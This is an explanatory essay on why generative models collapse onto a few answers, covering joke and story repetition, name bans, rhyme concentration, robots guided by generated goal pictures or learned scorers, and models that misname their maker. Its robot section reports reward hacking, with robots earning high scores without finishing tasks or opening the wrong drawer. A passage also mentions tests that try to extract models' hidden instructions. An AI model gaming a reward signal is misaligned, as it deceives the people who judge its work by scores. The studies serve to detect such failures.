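| Request | Jokes: variety score | Jokes: human rating | Stories: variety score | Stories: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 30.0 | 1.83 | 22.2 | 2.74 |
| Five answers | 58.8 | 2.93 | 29.6 | 2.76 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 62.5 | 3.01 | 34.7 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list of five. Including probabilities made more difference for stories. The quality of the jokes, as scored by another language model, hardly changed, from 84.0 for single jokes to 82.8 for lists with or without probabilities.

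A model writing a list can use its earlier items to avoid repeats, but separate lists can still contain the same items. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a US state 100 times, it answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, the model gave 100 answers in five lists of 20. It named 20 different states, and "California" came up five times. If no list repeated a state, all five lists must have contained the same 20 states.

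The variety score for jokes can hide this kind of repetition. The 30 jokes on each topic came from six lists of five. If all six lists were identical, each joke would match only five of the other 29, and the score would still be 83% of what 30 different jokes would get. Asking for a list evidently helps someone who wants five ideas, but it is less clear how much it helps if thousands of people each ask for a list and use the first item.

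Other researchers found little benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had covered 93% and verbalized sampling 87%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 94%.

### Models that are too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that some trained models give more varied answers than people do, which preference training alone would not explain. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided it by the same probability for the people the model was meant to imitate. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a higher one means too much repetition, and a lower one means too much variety.

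When the three jokes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two answers match with probability $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$. Sharpening the distribution with a power of 5 increases the chance of a match to 0.85, about 2.2 times the original.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families. In one experiment, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models were too repetitive, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth's was close to 1. In another experiment, the models wrote programs, which the researchers compared by structure rather than by exact match. Both Gemma models were too repetitive, but both Qwen models were too varied, with the lowest ratio at 0.74.

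One of those Qwen models had been too repetitive on the surveys. Sharpening alone wouldn't leave a model too repetitive on surveys and too varied at programming, unless it started out far too varied at programming. The programming comparison is weak, though, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid code, and there are more ways to write an incorrect program than a correct one.

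Further fine-tuning corrected both kinds of error. When Skobelev and colleagues trained the models on real survey answers, the median ratios for all four models settled within 10% of the ideal on all three surveys once there were more than about 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could make the error worse. The model whose ratio had started close to 1 saw it rise to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

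They also proved that a model which predicts the target answers well enough can't be far off in variety. If $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ are the matching probabilities for the target and the model, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The term under the root measures how much worse the model predicts the target's answers than the target's own probabilities would. It is zero when the model imitates the target perfectly, and when it is 0.01, the matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

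Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards its examples, so whether it narrows the model depends on how varied they are. Sample replies written in one assistant's voice vary less than answers from thousands of survey respondents, which may be why fine-tuning did most of the narrowing in the one-word census. Studies disagree about which training stage usually narrows models most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it, and Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison in which the answer depended on the model family.

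Training on rewards can also restore variety, if varied answers earn more reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B to answer each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer earned extra reward for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if it passed a quality threshold. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18. Its scores on tests of general ability also rose. But the extra variety depends on putting a role number in the prompt. Without one, the model is meant to behave as usual, so a user who just asks for a shade of blue may not notice a difference.

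### Why 25 jokes and not one

The model must have stored the 25 jokes, because sharpening could not reproduce other people's puns word for word. Storage alone doesn't explain why there were so few, since a model that had stored thousands of jokes and produced them in proportion to how often they appeared in its training data would probably have produced many more than 25.

Sharpening could have hidden other jokes in the model. Suppose that training raised the original probabilities to the power 5. A joke that started out half as likely as the rarest of the 25 would then be told $1/2^5$, or 1/32, as often. ChatGPT told the rarest joke five times in about a thousand, so the less likely joke would come up about once in 6,500 requests. Many jokes that were not especially rare before training could therefore still be in the model without appearing in an experiment of this size.

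The same calculation suggests that the sharpening was much weaker than GX-Chen and colleagues' formula allows. ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 140 times and the fourth most common joke 119 times. With a power of 5, their initial probabilities would have had to be within about 3.5% of each other. At the extreme settings, even a tiny difference in initial probability or reward would have left only one of them. Either the penalty was stronger than in those settings, or training stopped long before the optimum.

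Preference training is a plausible cause of the sharpening, but the joke counts can't confirm it. A low temperature on the ChatGPT website would have had the same effect, and so would fine-tuning examples that repeated the same few jokes, which is close to what Jentzsch and Kersting suspected. Writing as an assistant may also have been enough, as in Fortier and colleagues' experiment with metaphors.

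Researchers could test this properly with an open model such as OLMo. They could ask it for a joke a thousand times after each stage of training, and count how often each joke occurs in the pretraining text and in the fine-tuning examples. If the same jokes were the most common from the start and only their shares grew, sharpening would be the better explanation. If a new favourite appeared after fine-tuning, researchers could look for it first in the examples used at that stage.

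## "Write a story": Elias the lighthouse keeper

Nobody has found a source for Elias, although Hamilton and Mimno looked in novels, on the web and in the training data of one language model. By contrast, a web search was enough to find all 25 of the jokes that ChatGPT told most often.

The researchers gave four models five requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and ran each request 1,000 times on each model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small reasoning version of OLMo. The researchers chose small models to save money, but observed that large models from the same families write similar stories. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% "keeper" and 26.5% "Elias". In one of Gemini's stories, Elias has spent forty years looking after an obsidian lighthouse that signals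 to the stars. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then had another language model list the names, places and jobs in every story, and used change-point detection to separate the most common words from the rest. This gave 11 words: the three above, the names Mara and Elara, and the jobs baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor. At least one of these appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Adding another 50 words raised the share to 98%.

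At least one of the words "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias" appeared in 66.6% of the stories. An anonymous website about these names, *Elias & Clara*, misreports this as Elias the lighthouse keeper appearing in nearly two thirds of them, when barely a quarter mention an Elias.

### One story or four

Hamilton said that language models "all tend to write the exact same one", according to the news report *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026). The rates for each model, in mentions per million words, show larger differences than this suggests:

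| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories. GPT usually wrote about Mara and OLMo about Elara, while Claude wrote about lighthouses more than any other model but almost never included an Elias in those stories. The models share a setting and a kind of name, but the most common name differs from model to model. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models draw a name, a job and a place from a common pool, and 49.1% of the stories contained one of each from the list of 61 words.

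### The search for a source

The average story had 640 words. Across all four models, "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, which is about one and a half times per story, or six times in each story that had an Elias. Hamilton and Mimno compared such rates with those in several collections of text. Here are six of the words, again per million:

| Word | Novels | Fiction on the web | OLMo's post-training fiction | OLMo's own stories |
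|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the four models' stories as in the 2,700 English novels, which were published between 2007 and 2021. Amateur writers seldom use the name either, and only 50 of 272,600 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum had an Elias. Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words because they were common in the models' output, so the words were bound to be somewhat more common there than in other texts, but selection can't account for a gap this large.

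The web fiction comes from OLMo 3's pretraining data, which its developers publish. Hamilton and Mimno trained a program to pick out the fiction, and found the names only slightly more common there than in the rest of the data. The same program found 78,958 stories in the post-training data. "Elias" was about 20 times as common in these as in novels, but still far less common than in the models' output. Only 3,053 of the stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words, and that count includes stories that merely mentioned a mayor or a baker.

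These results rule out the simplest version of the frequency prediction. If models wrote the kinds of stories that appeared most often in training, OLMo would write fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, which were among the main subjects of the stories in its post-training data.

Chatbots are also unlikely to be copying one well-known character. A character as famous as Mario would appear often in novels or on the web. Chatbots sometimes give Elias the surname Thorne, and 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that people weren't searching Google for "Elias Thorne" until late 2025. An obscure character could still be the source. *Elias & Clara* mentions a 2015 novel for teenagers with an Elias and a Clara among lighthouse keepers. But almost any pair of ordinary names will turn up if you search enough novels,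 and one novel would have been a tiny part of the training data.

A weaker version of the frequency prediction does better. In OLMo's post-training fiction, Elara is the most common of the three names, followed by Elias and then Mara, and the order is the same in OLMo's own stories. Sharpening also gives roughly the right proportions. In the training stories, Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias, and Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara. Raising these ratios to the power 2.7 gives about 7 and 11, close to the 7.4 and 10.5 in OLMo's output.

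Three names are very little evidence, though, and the jobs don't follow the pattern. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the training stories, so the same sharpening should have made it about 15 times as common in the output. But OLMo wrote "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor". Perhaps mayors in the training stories are mostly minor characters, which word counts don't distinguish from main ones.

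The names also help test the timing prediction. In the web fiction from pretraining, Mara is the most common of these names and Elara the least common, the reverse of their order in OLMo's output. If OLMo's most frequent names came from pretraining and later training had only strengthened the pattern, Mara should have stayed ahead. Post-training is therefore the more likely source of the names. To check this, someone could give the pretrained version of OLMo the opening of a story and count the names it produces.

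### How 3,053 stories could outweigh 75,000

If OLMo learned its lighthouse stories in post-training, it learned them from a small minority of the stories there. This minority may have so much influence partly because most of the other stories don't fit a request as open as "write a story". Fan fiction about a particular cartoon, for example, presumably answers a request that names the cartoon. The stories with the 11 words were most concentrated among generic fiction, which suits an open request better. In the exemplar formula with a sensitivity of 2, the 3,053 stories would supply 88% of the answers if the others were 2.6 units further from the request. Nobody has measured these distances. It would help to know how many of the 78,958 stories answered an open request, and how many of those had a lighthouse.

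Hamilton and Mimno suggest another reason, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material. Many of the training stories contain such characters, adult material or crude humour, and OLMo seldom writes any of these. But avoidance can't be the whole explanation, because even if training ruled out nine tenths of the stories without the 11 words, stories with those words would make up only 29% of what was left.

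A preference for safe stories could account for the rest. By the formula for preference training, if such stories received a reward half a point higher than others, their share would rise from 3.9% to 86% at a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1. The data give slight evidence of such a preference, since the 11 words occur in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted ones. If raters favour lighthouse stories, the words should be rarer in the rejected answers, which anyone with the data could check.

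Other language models may also have written many of the training stories. About three quarters of the 78,958 stories came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users, or from datasets derived from it. Only 2.6% of these contained one of the 11 words, compared with 6.9% and 5.4% in two other datasets whose names include "r1" and "qwq", apparently after the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The best clue is "Elara", which almost never appears in the novels but is the most common of the three names in the post-training fiction. Its presence there is hard to explain unless a machine wrote the stories. If so, OLMo learned the pattern from other models, but this doesn't explain how the first of them learned it.

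Hamilton and Mimno think that all current models probably learned from the same sort of preference data, but they could search only OLMo's. Gemini is the model that writes most about Elias, and outsiders have no comparable Gemini data to search. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* says they traced Elias to his source documents. This overstates what they did, because they counted words and didn't retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

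### Counting characters who share a name

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, published in November 2026, covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. The requests were more specific than "write a story" because each story had to include five given things in a fixed order. The models still used their favourite names, and Elias was Gemini's most common character in all four languages.

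The researchers measured concentration by the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ characters and there are $N$ characters in all, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose a model's stories have ten characters, of whom four are called Elias, three are called Mara, and the other three each have a unique name. The chance of a collision is $(4 \times 3 + 3 \times 2)/(10 \times 9)$, or 20%. If someone bans Elias and Mara, and the model then calls three of the ten characters Hemlock and gives each of the others a unique name, the chance falls to $6/90$, or 6.7%. But every remaining collision is between characters called Hemlock, a name that wasn't a favourite before. The researchers therefore report collisions between old favourites (names given to at least 2% of characters in the model's ordinary output)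 separately from collisions between other names.

With no attempt to prevent repetition, the average chance of a collision was 7.3%. The models' favourites weren't simply popular names. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in official registers. In French, Léo topped both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. Letting models reason before they wrote had made jokes more varied, but it slightly raised the collision rate for stories in all four model families where the researchers could compare.

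### Banning names

The researchers then told each model not to use its own 20 most common names. They also tried a method that tracks names already used. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then suggests five sets of names and gives each set a probability. A program picks the most probable set in which no name has reached 2% of the characters, either in the model's ordinary output or in the current series of stories. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the least overused names. The averages were:

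| | Collisions, old favourites | Collisions, other names | Characters with the most common name | English characters with a registered first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 7.0% | 0.2% | 21% | 52% |
| Top 20 names banned | 0.2% | 1.4% | 8% | 20% |
| Names tracked | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 44% |

The ban led the models to repeat new names. Gemma had named 68 characters Tiber in about 200 stories, and after the ban it named 44 Hemlock. Ministral went from 30 characters named Elias to 42 named Veyra. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, named 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its collision rate nearly tripled.

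The researchers call this a balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. On average, though, collisions between new names rose by only 1.2 percentage points, while those between old favourites fell by 6.8. The more consistent drawback was that the names became stranger. The share of characters with a registered first name more than halved in English and Spanish, and in German it fell from 43% to 9%.

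Tracking cut collisions by 95% but used about three times as many tokens as usual. Most of the reduction came from the blanks and the five sets of suggestions, which cut collisions by 89% even when the program ignored how often a name had already appeared. But without tracking, a favourite name could persist indefinitely. One Qwen model gave the name Elara to 9 to 12% of its characters throughout a run of 209 stories, whereas with tracking the name soon disappeared.

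The 95% figure makes the tracking method look somewhat better than it is, because the measure treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and surnames were far more common under tracking than in ordinary output. Counting only first names raises the collision rate under tracking from 0.4% to 1.0%. Simply asking a model to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

### Did the next name in line take over?

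According to the replacement prediction, a model with its top 20 names banned should have used its 21st and 22nd, which would presumably have been about as ordinary. Hemlock, Veyra and Zorvath look more like newly invented names.

But the ban was an imperfect test because it changed the request as well as blocking the answers. A writer given a list of 20 forbidden names might reasonably conclude that the client wants something unusual. The list may have shifted the models' output in a similar way, just as a request for an unusual fruit brought up durian. A negative prompt for an image generator avoids some of this problem because it leaves the user's words unchanged. The equivalent for language models would be to set the probabilities of the banned names to zero as the model writes, without mentioning them in the prompt.

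The study includes one case closer to this, a version of Gemma whose developers had trained it to avoid overused names and phrases. With no ban in the prompt, it had half the collision rate of the ordinary version. Tiber was still its most common name, but Elara dropped out, Elias moved up from third to second, and Flora became third. This looks more like the next most common names replacing one that dropped out, but it is only one model.

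The replacements under tracking, however, include Elian, Elowen and Kaelen, which sound a lot like Elias and Elara. If each favourite were a separate stored character, there would be no reason for the next one to sound similar. A general idea of what story names sound like, which is closer to a prototype, would explain the similarity better.

### Rhymes that models know and seldom use

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found far more variety in models' poems than a small sample would suggest. This makes collapse more surprising than it would be if models knew only a few names and settings. Matthews and Hamilton collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 models, in 15 forms such as the haiku and the sonnet and on 248 subjects. They identified rhymes by looking up the last words of nearby lines in a pronouncing dictionary. Even by their strictest count, which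 included only rhymes between lines at most two apart, every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words and used at least 9,817 different rhyming pairs.

Yet the most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31 to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. For a model with 10,000 pairs, that 1% is about 100 pairs. In a collection of 1,442 published poems by people, the top 1% accounted for 12%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most pairs in such a small collection occur only once or twice. The rhymes in a million human poems would probably be more concentrated.

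As with the stories, some patterns were common to all the models and others were specific to one family. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy rather than incapable. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *CreativityNeuro*, where they made six small models' answers more varied just by scaling up some of their existing parameters. But the rare rhymes in the poems came from about 70,000 different prompts. A poem about incarceration needs different words from one about the sea, so some of the variety must have come from the subjects. The results don't show that a model would use its rarer rhymes if given the same prompt 70,000 times.

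The names are better evidence on that point, because the required elements of each story were the same for every method. In about 200 stories, the average model used 75 different names when left alone and 206 with tracking, partly because the blanks led it to name more characters. The models could produce the other names all along, as one would expect from sharpening.

### Is Elias a memorized individual?

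Elias is probably not a stored individual in the way that Mario is. A generator that has stored Mario reproduces his cap, moustache and overalls together, but Elias's name, surname and setting also appear separately. Claude writes about lighthouses without Elias, and GPT and OLMo usually give their characters other names. The models also give his surname to other characters, writing about Kaelen Thorne as well as Kaelen Voss and Luna Voss. We would expect this if models combine favourite parts, as the students in Jern and Kemp's experiments did. "Elias the lighthouse keeper" would then combine a name that Gemini overuses with a setting that all four models overuse.

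*Elias & Clara* reports a small test of whether models treat Elias as an existing character. Asked to name the lead in a literary love story, models mostly answered Romeo or Elizabeth. When they wrote love stories of their own, 30% of the stories had an Elias and 23% a Clara. The models' output evidently differs depending on whether they are asked to recall a character or invent one. But the test can't show that they invented Elias from scratch, because they could also have taken him from training stories that nobody thinks of as literature.

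That possibility matters for the wider definition of memorization, which covers recurring figures. Hamilton and Mimno have published the identifiers of the post-training stories that contain the 11 words, so others can read them. If many of the Eliases in those stories keep lighthouses and share other details that OLMo repeats, then OLMo has stored a character, even though no human author made him famous. If their jobs and other details vary from story to story, OLMo has only learned to use the name often.

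The answer may also be different for newer models. 404 Media found Elias Thorne in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites, so web text collected today mentions him far more often than OLMo's pretraining data did. A model trained on that text could store him much as image generators store Mario.

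## Setting a machine a goal by describing it

Repeatedly meeting Elias does a reader very little harm, but the harm can be greater when a description tells a machine what to bring about, because the machine acts on whatever answer it gets.

Robots are the best-studied example. Users usually describe a result, such as a tidy table, and leave the details to the robot. Engineers turn the description into a target in two main ways. Either a generator makes a picture of the finished state and the robot tries to reproduce that state, or a model scores how well the scene fits the description and the robot learns to raise the score.

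### Copying a generated picture

Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns (2022), in *DALL-E-Bot*, describe a robot arm that arranges objects on a table:

1. The robot photographs the table, and software names the objects.
2. The program turns the names into a prompt, such as "A fork, a knife, a plate, and a spoon, top-down".
3. The image generator DALL-E 2 draws a batch of pictures from the prompt.
4. The program picks one picture and matches each real object to a drawn one.
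5. The arm moves each object to its place in the picture.

The robot takes the fork's position from the generator's picture, because nobody specifies it. The generator bases that position on the tables in its training pictures, so any collapse onto one arrangement happens when it draws. If nine in ten training pictures show the fork to the left of the plate, the robot will usually put it there.

Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, used generated pictures for tasks that take several movements. Their system, SuSIE, gives an image editor the user's command and a photograph of the scene, and the editor draws how the scene should look a little later. A controller moves the robot towards the drawn scene for a fixed number of steps, and then the cycle repeats with a new photograph.

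The controller never receives the command. This makes it easier to train, since it only has to learn how to get from one picture to another, but it also can't detect when the editor has drawn the wrong goal. The next photograph then shows the robot moving toward the wrong object, and the editor may continue from there. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of drift in SuSIE and in a similar system that generates short videos, and found that strong guidance didn't eliminate it.

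Some newer robots have a safeguard against this. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that receives the command as well as the generated pictures, so a bad picture doesn't necessarily determine the outcome.

### Raising a score

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid without a target picture. They used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into vectors and has learned to give a picture and its caption similar ones. The reward for a state $s$ is

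$$R(s) = \frac{g \cdot v(s)}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert v(s) \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the vector for the description and $v(s)$ is the vector for a picture of the state. The reward is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Training changes the humanoid's behaviour by trial and error to make this number as high as possible.

The description "a humanoid robot kneeling" was enough to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel. It also learned to stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. One of the researchers judged all 100 attempts at each of these tasks successful. The humanoid put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that its body can't balance on one round foot, and that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing.

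A scorer only ranks states, so when the result collapses to one particular individual, the ranking must be the cause. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so a state that looks like the usual picture for a caption should score well. Suppose a program edits a picture step by step to raise its score for "videogame, plumber". If the best picture of Mario scores 0.31 and the best picture of an unknown plumber scores 0.30, the program will end up with Mario, although both fit the description.

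The score can also depend on things unrelated to the task. Success at kneeling rose from 36% to 91% when the researchers gave the humanoid and its surroundings more realistic textures, which made the scene look more like the pictures CLIP had learned from.

Later scorers are much more capable, but they still make mistakes that robots can learn to exploit. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put the toy. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch with a model's score as the only reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did the scoring, the robots quickly learned behaviour that scored well without completing the task. Robots learned 24 of 40 tasks with a scorer that the researchers had trained to follow progress through a video,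 and fewer than ten with the general models.

### Frequent mistakes and high-scoring mistakes

A program that uses a sample from the generator as its target makes each mistake about as often as the generator does. If the generator produces Mario 55% of the time, he will be the target 55% of the time, and a one-in-a-million mistake will practically never matter. A program that maximises a score can make that same mistake every time, if the mistake scores highest and training finds it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a task in which a robot had to fit a nut. The scorer often marked the task as done too early, and a robot trained on its output learned to produce these false successes and never solved the task.

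Such failures are easy to notice, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that accompanied a rise in the success rate. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained its controller on scores from Robometer, a model made for judging robots, and checked in the simulator which drawer had moved. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they used the simulator's own record of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot, training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

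The formula for preference training explains this, because it multiplies the original probability of each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. Suppose that the score $r$ is 0.60 for the right drawer, 0.65 for the wrong one and 0.05 for failures that open neither:

| Outcome | Before training | Mild optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$) | Hard optimisation ($\beta = 0.02$) |
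|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 31% | 9% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 28% | 91% |
| Neither | 69% | 41% | 0% |

At first, both drawers gain at the expense of the obvious failures, and anyone who tracks only the success rate sees it nearly double. Harder optimisation then favours whichever drawer scores higher, even if the difference is tiny.

The usual check on a scorer can also miss the problem. A randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the chance was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from random scoring, and in a second set-up it was 37%. Most failures in the overall figure were obvious ones that any scorer would rate low.

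### Features nobody asked for

Whichever method a machine uses, its answer may have features nobody asked for, lack a feature somebody asked for, or be old when the request was for something new.

Extra features in a picture are a problem for a robot that copies it. DALL-E 2 sometimes added objects that weren't in the prompt, and a robot can't move a glass that isn't on the table. Kapelyukh and colleagues therefore discarded pictures with overlapping objects or the wrong number of objects, then picked the picture whose objects best matched the real ones. Forty people rated the resulting tables from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.46 with this selection and 5.95 when the robot always used the first picture. Extra objects can't account for the whole difference, since the selection also removed pictures with objects missing.

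Newer generators still make unrequested changes. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing robot controllers in a simulator, using goal pictures from nine generators. With pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, the better controller completed 63.3% of single steps but only 4.4% of five-step tasks. If the steps had been independent, it would have completed about 10% of the five-step tasks. The generator had to start each new picture from its previous one, so unrequested changes accumulated.

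Chatterjee and colleagues did better with a small open model that they had trained to mark where an object is and where it should end up before drawing. Its pictures led to success in 30.9% of five-step tasks. Part of this lead may be due to the model having trained on pictures from the same simulator. In a second simulator, built to resemble real robot trials, Gemini came first with 12 successes in 96 attempts, compared with ten for the best version of the small model.

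*GIFT* (2026) tries to prevent unrequested changes by prompting for two pictures side by side, one of the current scene and one of the same scene after the task, and by blending features of the original into the new picture. None of these studies reports whether the same unrequested objects kept appearing, so the additions may be varied mistakes rather than collapse.

### Features that go missing

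*Further Trouble in Hinton City* discusses a case in which someone asked an image generator for a video-game controller designed for one hand and got the standard two-handed kind. A glass of wine filled to the brim was a similar test, because most photographs show glasses that are partly full. Marcus concluded that generators store standard pictures of controllers and tend to reproduce them. But a prototype model would fail in the same way, because nearly all controllers look alike and their average is also a standard controller. The generator could also produce the design, since someone else got a one-handed controller from Midjourney with a 245-word prompt that described a teardrop shape and said where the palm and thumb should go.

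These examples come from older generators and involve only a few attempts. Chatterjee and colleagues' results are a better guide to generators in 2026. The better controller succeeded in 73.6% of single steps when it received real pictures of the finished state, compared with 63.3% with pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 60.2% with pictures from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Flaws in the generated pictures therefore lowered success by 10 to 13 percentage points. How often a generator drew the right object in the right final state strongly predicted the robot's success, with correlations of about 0.9. How realistic the pictures looked barely predicted it, so a realistic picture can still omit what the user asked for.

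A model trained on scenes in which the robot always does the same thing often repeats that action whatever the command. Ai and colleagues had many recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but none of the reverse, and then asked for the reverse. Earlier models did badly for this reason. The new model did much better, but only when it also received generated pictures of the next stage. Its picture generator had learned from web images and videos, where food presumably goes into fridges as well as out of them. Generated pictures can therefore correct a bias as well as introduce one, depending on whether the picture generator has the same bias.

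Showing the machine an example instead of describing it may not solve the problem. In *Can generative models generate novel objects the same as familiar objects?*, Xue (2025) taught image generators new words for particular objects without changing the generators themselves. People who judged the pictures found that in some settings the generators had learned familiar objects better than novel ones.

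### Old ideas in answer to requests for new ones

A request for a new research idea rules out every idea already published. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) tested whether language models' ideas meet that condition. An earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated a model's research proposals as more novel than people's. Those experts had no particular reason to suspect copying, but Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume the proposals they read were copied and to look for the source.

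The experts examined 50 documents about language technology. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rest had been showcased by earlier projects: four of Si and colleagues' proposals and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

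The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 in 12 of the 50 cases (24%). The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which nobody could reach the authors. Five of the 14 showpieces were among the confirmed cases. One of these five proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was a published paper's weighted adjacency matrix under another name.

The instruction to assume copying probably made the experts too suspicious. Authors upheld 12 of the accusations they answered and lowered the score in six. If they had upheld the unanswered ones at the same rate, the total would be about 32%. A larger problem is that the experts didn't examine human proposals under the same instruction. Human researchers also reinvent published methods, so without that comparison we can't tell how much worse the models are.

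The model may also have copied the papers from its prompt rather than from memory, because the program begins by searching for papers on the topic and uses them to generate ideas. Different proposals copied different papers, so this is not collapse on one individual. Gupta and Pruthi did find signs of a narrower range, though. For each topic, they compared the titles of model-written proposals with those of human papers. The proposals' titles were on average only 76% as spread out, even though the program had removed near-duplicates.

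### Assistants that give another company's name

Some language models name another company as their maker. *Just Ask* (2026) reports this for 11 of 41 models, in tests of whether an automated agent could extract their hidden instructions. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named different companies in answer to different prompts. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both studies used prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour, so ordinary users who ask a model who made it may get wrong answers less often.

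An image model asked for a video game plumber often draws Mario. Similarly, when developers train a model to play a helpful AI assistant, it seems to play the best-known one.

A simpler explanation is that the training data contain many sentences in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and the model repeats them. Such sentences are common on the web, and they get into fine-tuning data when developers use another company's model to generate it. *Just Ask* also points to training data as the likely cause. On this view, the model has learned how a sentence that starts with "I was created by" usually continues, and need not have stored a character.

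One way to distinguish the two explanations is to check whether a model that calls itself ChatGPT also adopts ChatGPT's other features. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists related mistakes, such as referring users to another company's documentation or claiming another model's abilities. But a model could pick up each of these mistakes from separate texts, so showing that it had stored a character would require testing whether they occur together in the same model. Some models changed their answer with the prompt, which suggests that they hadn't stored one, so the simpler explanation is enough for now.

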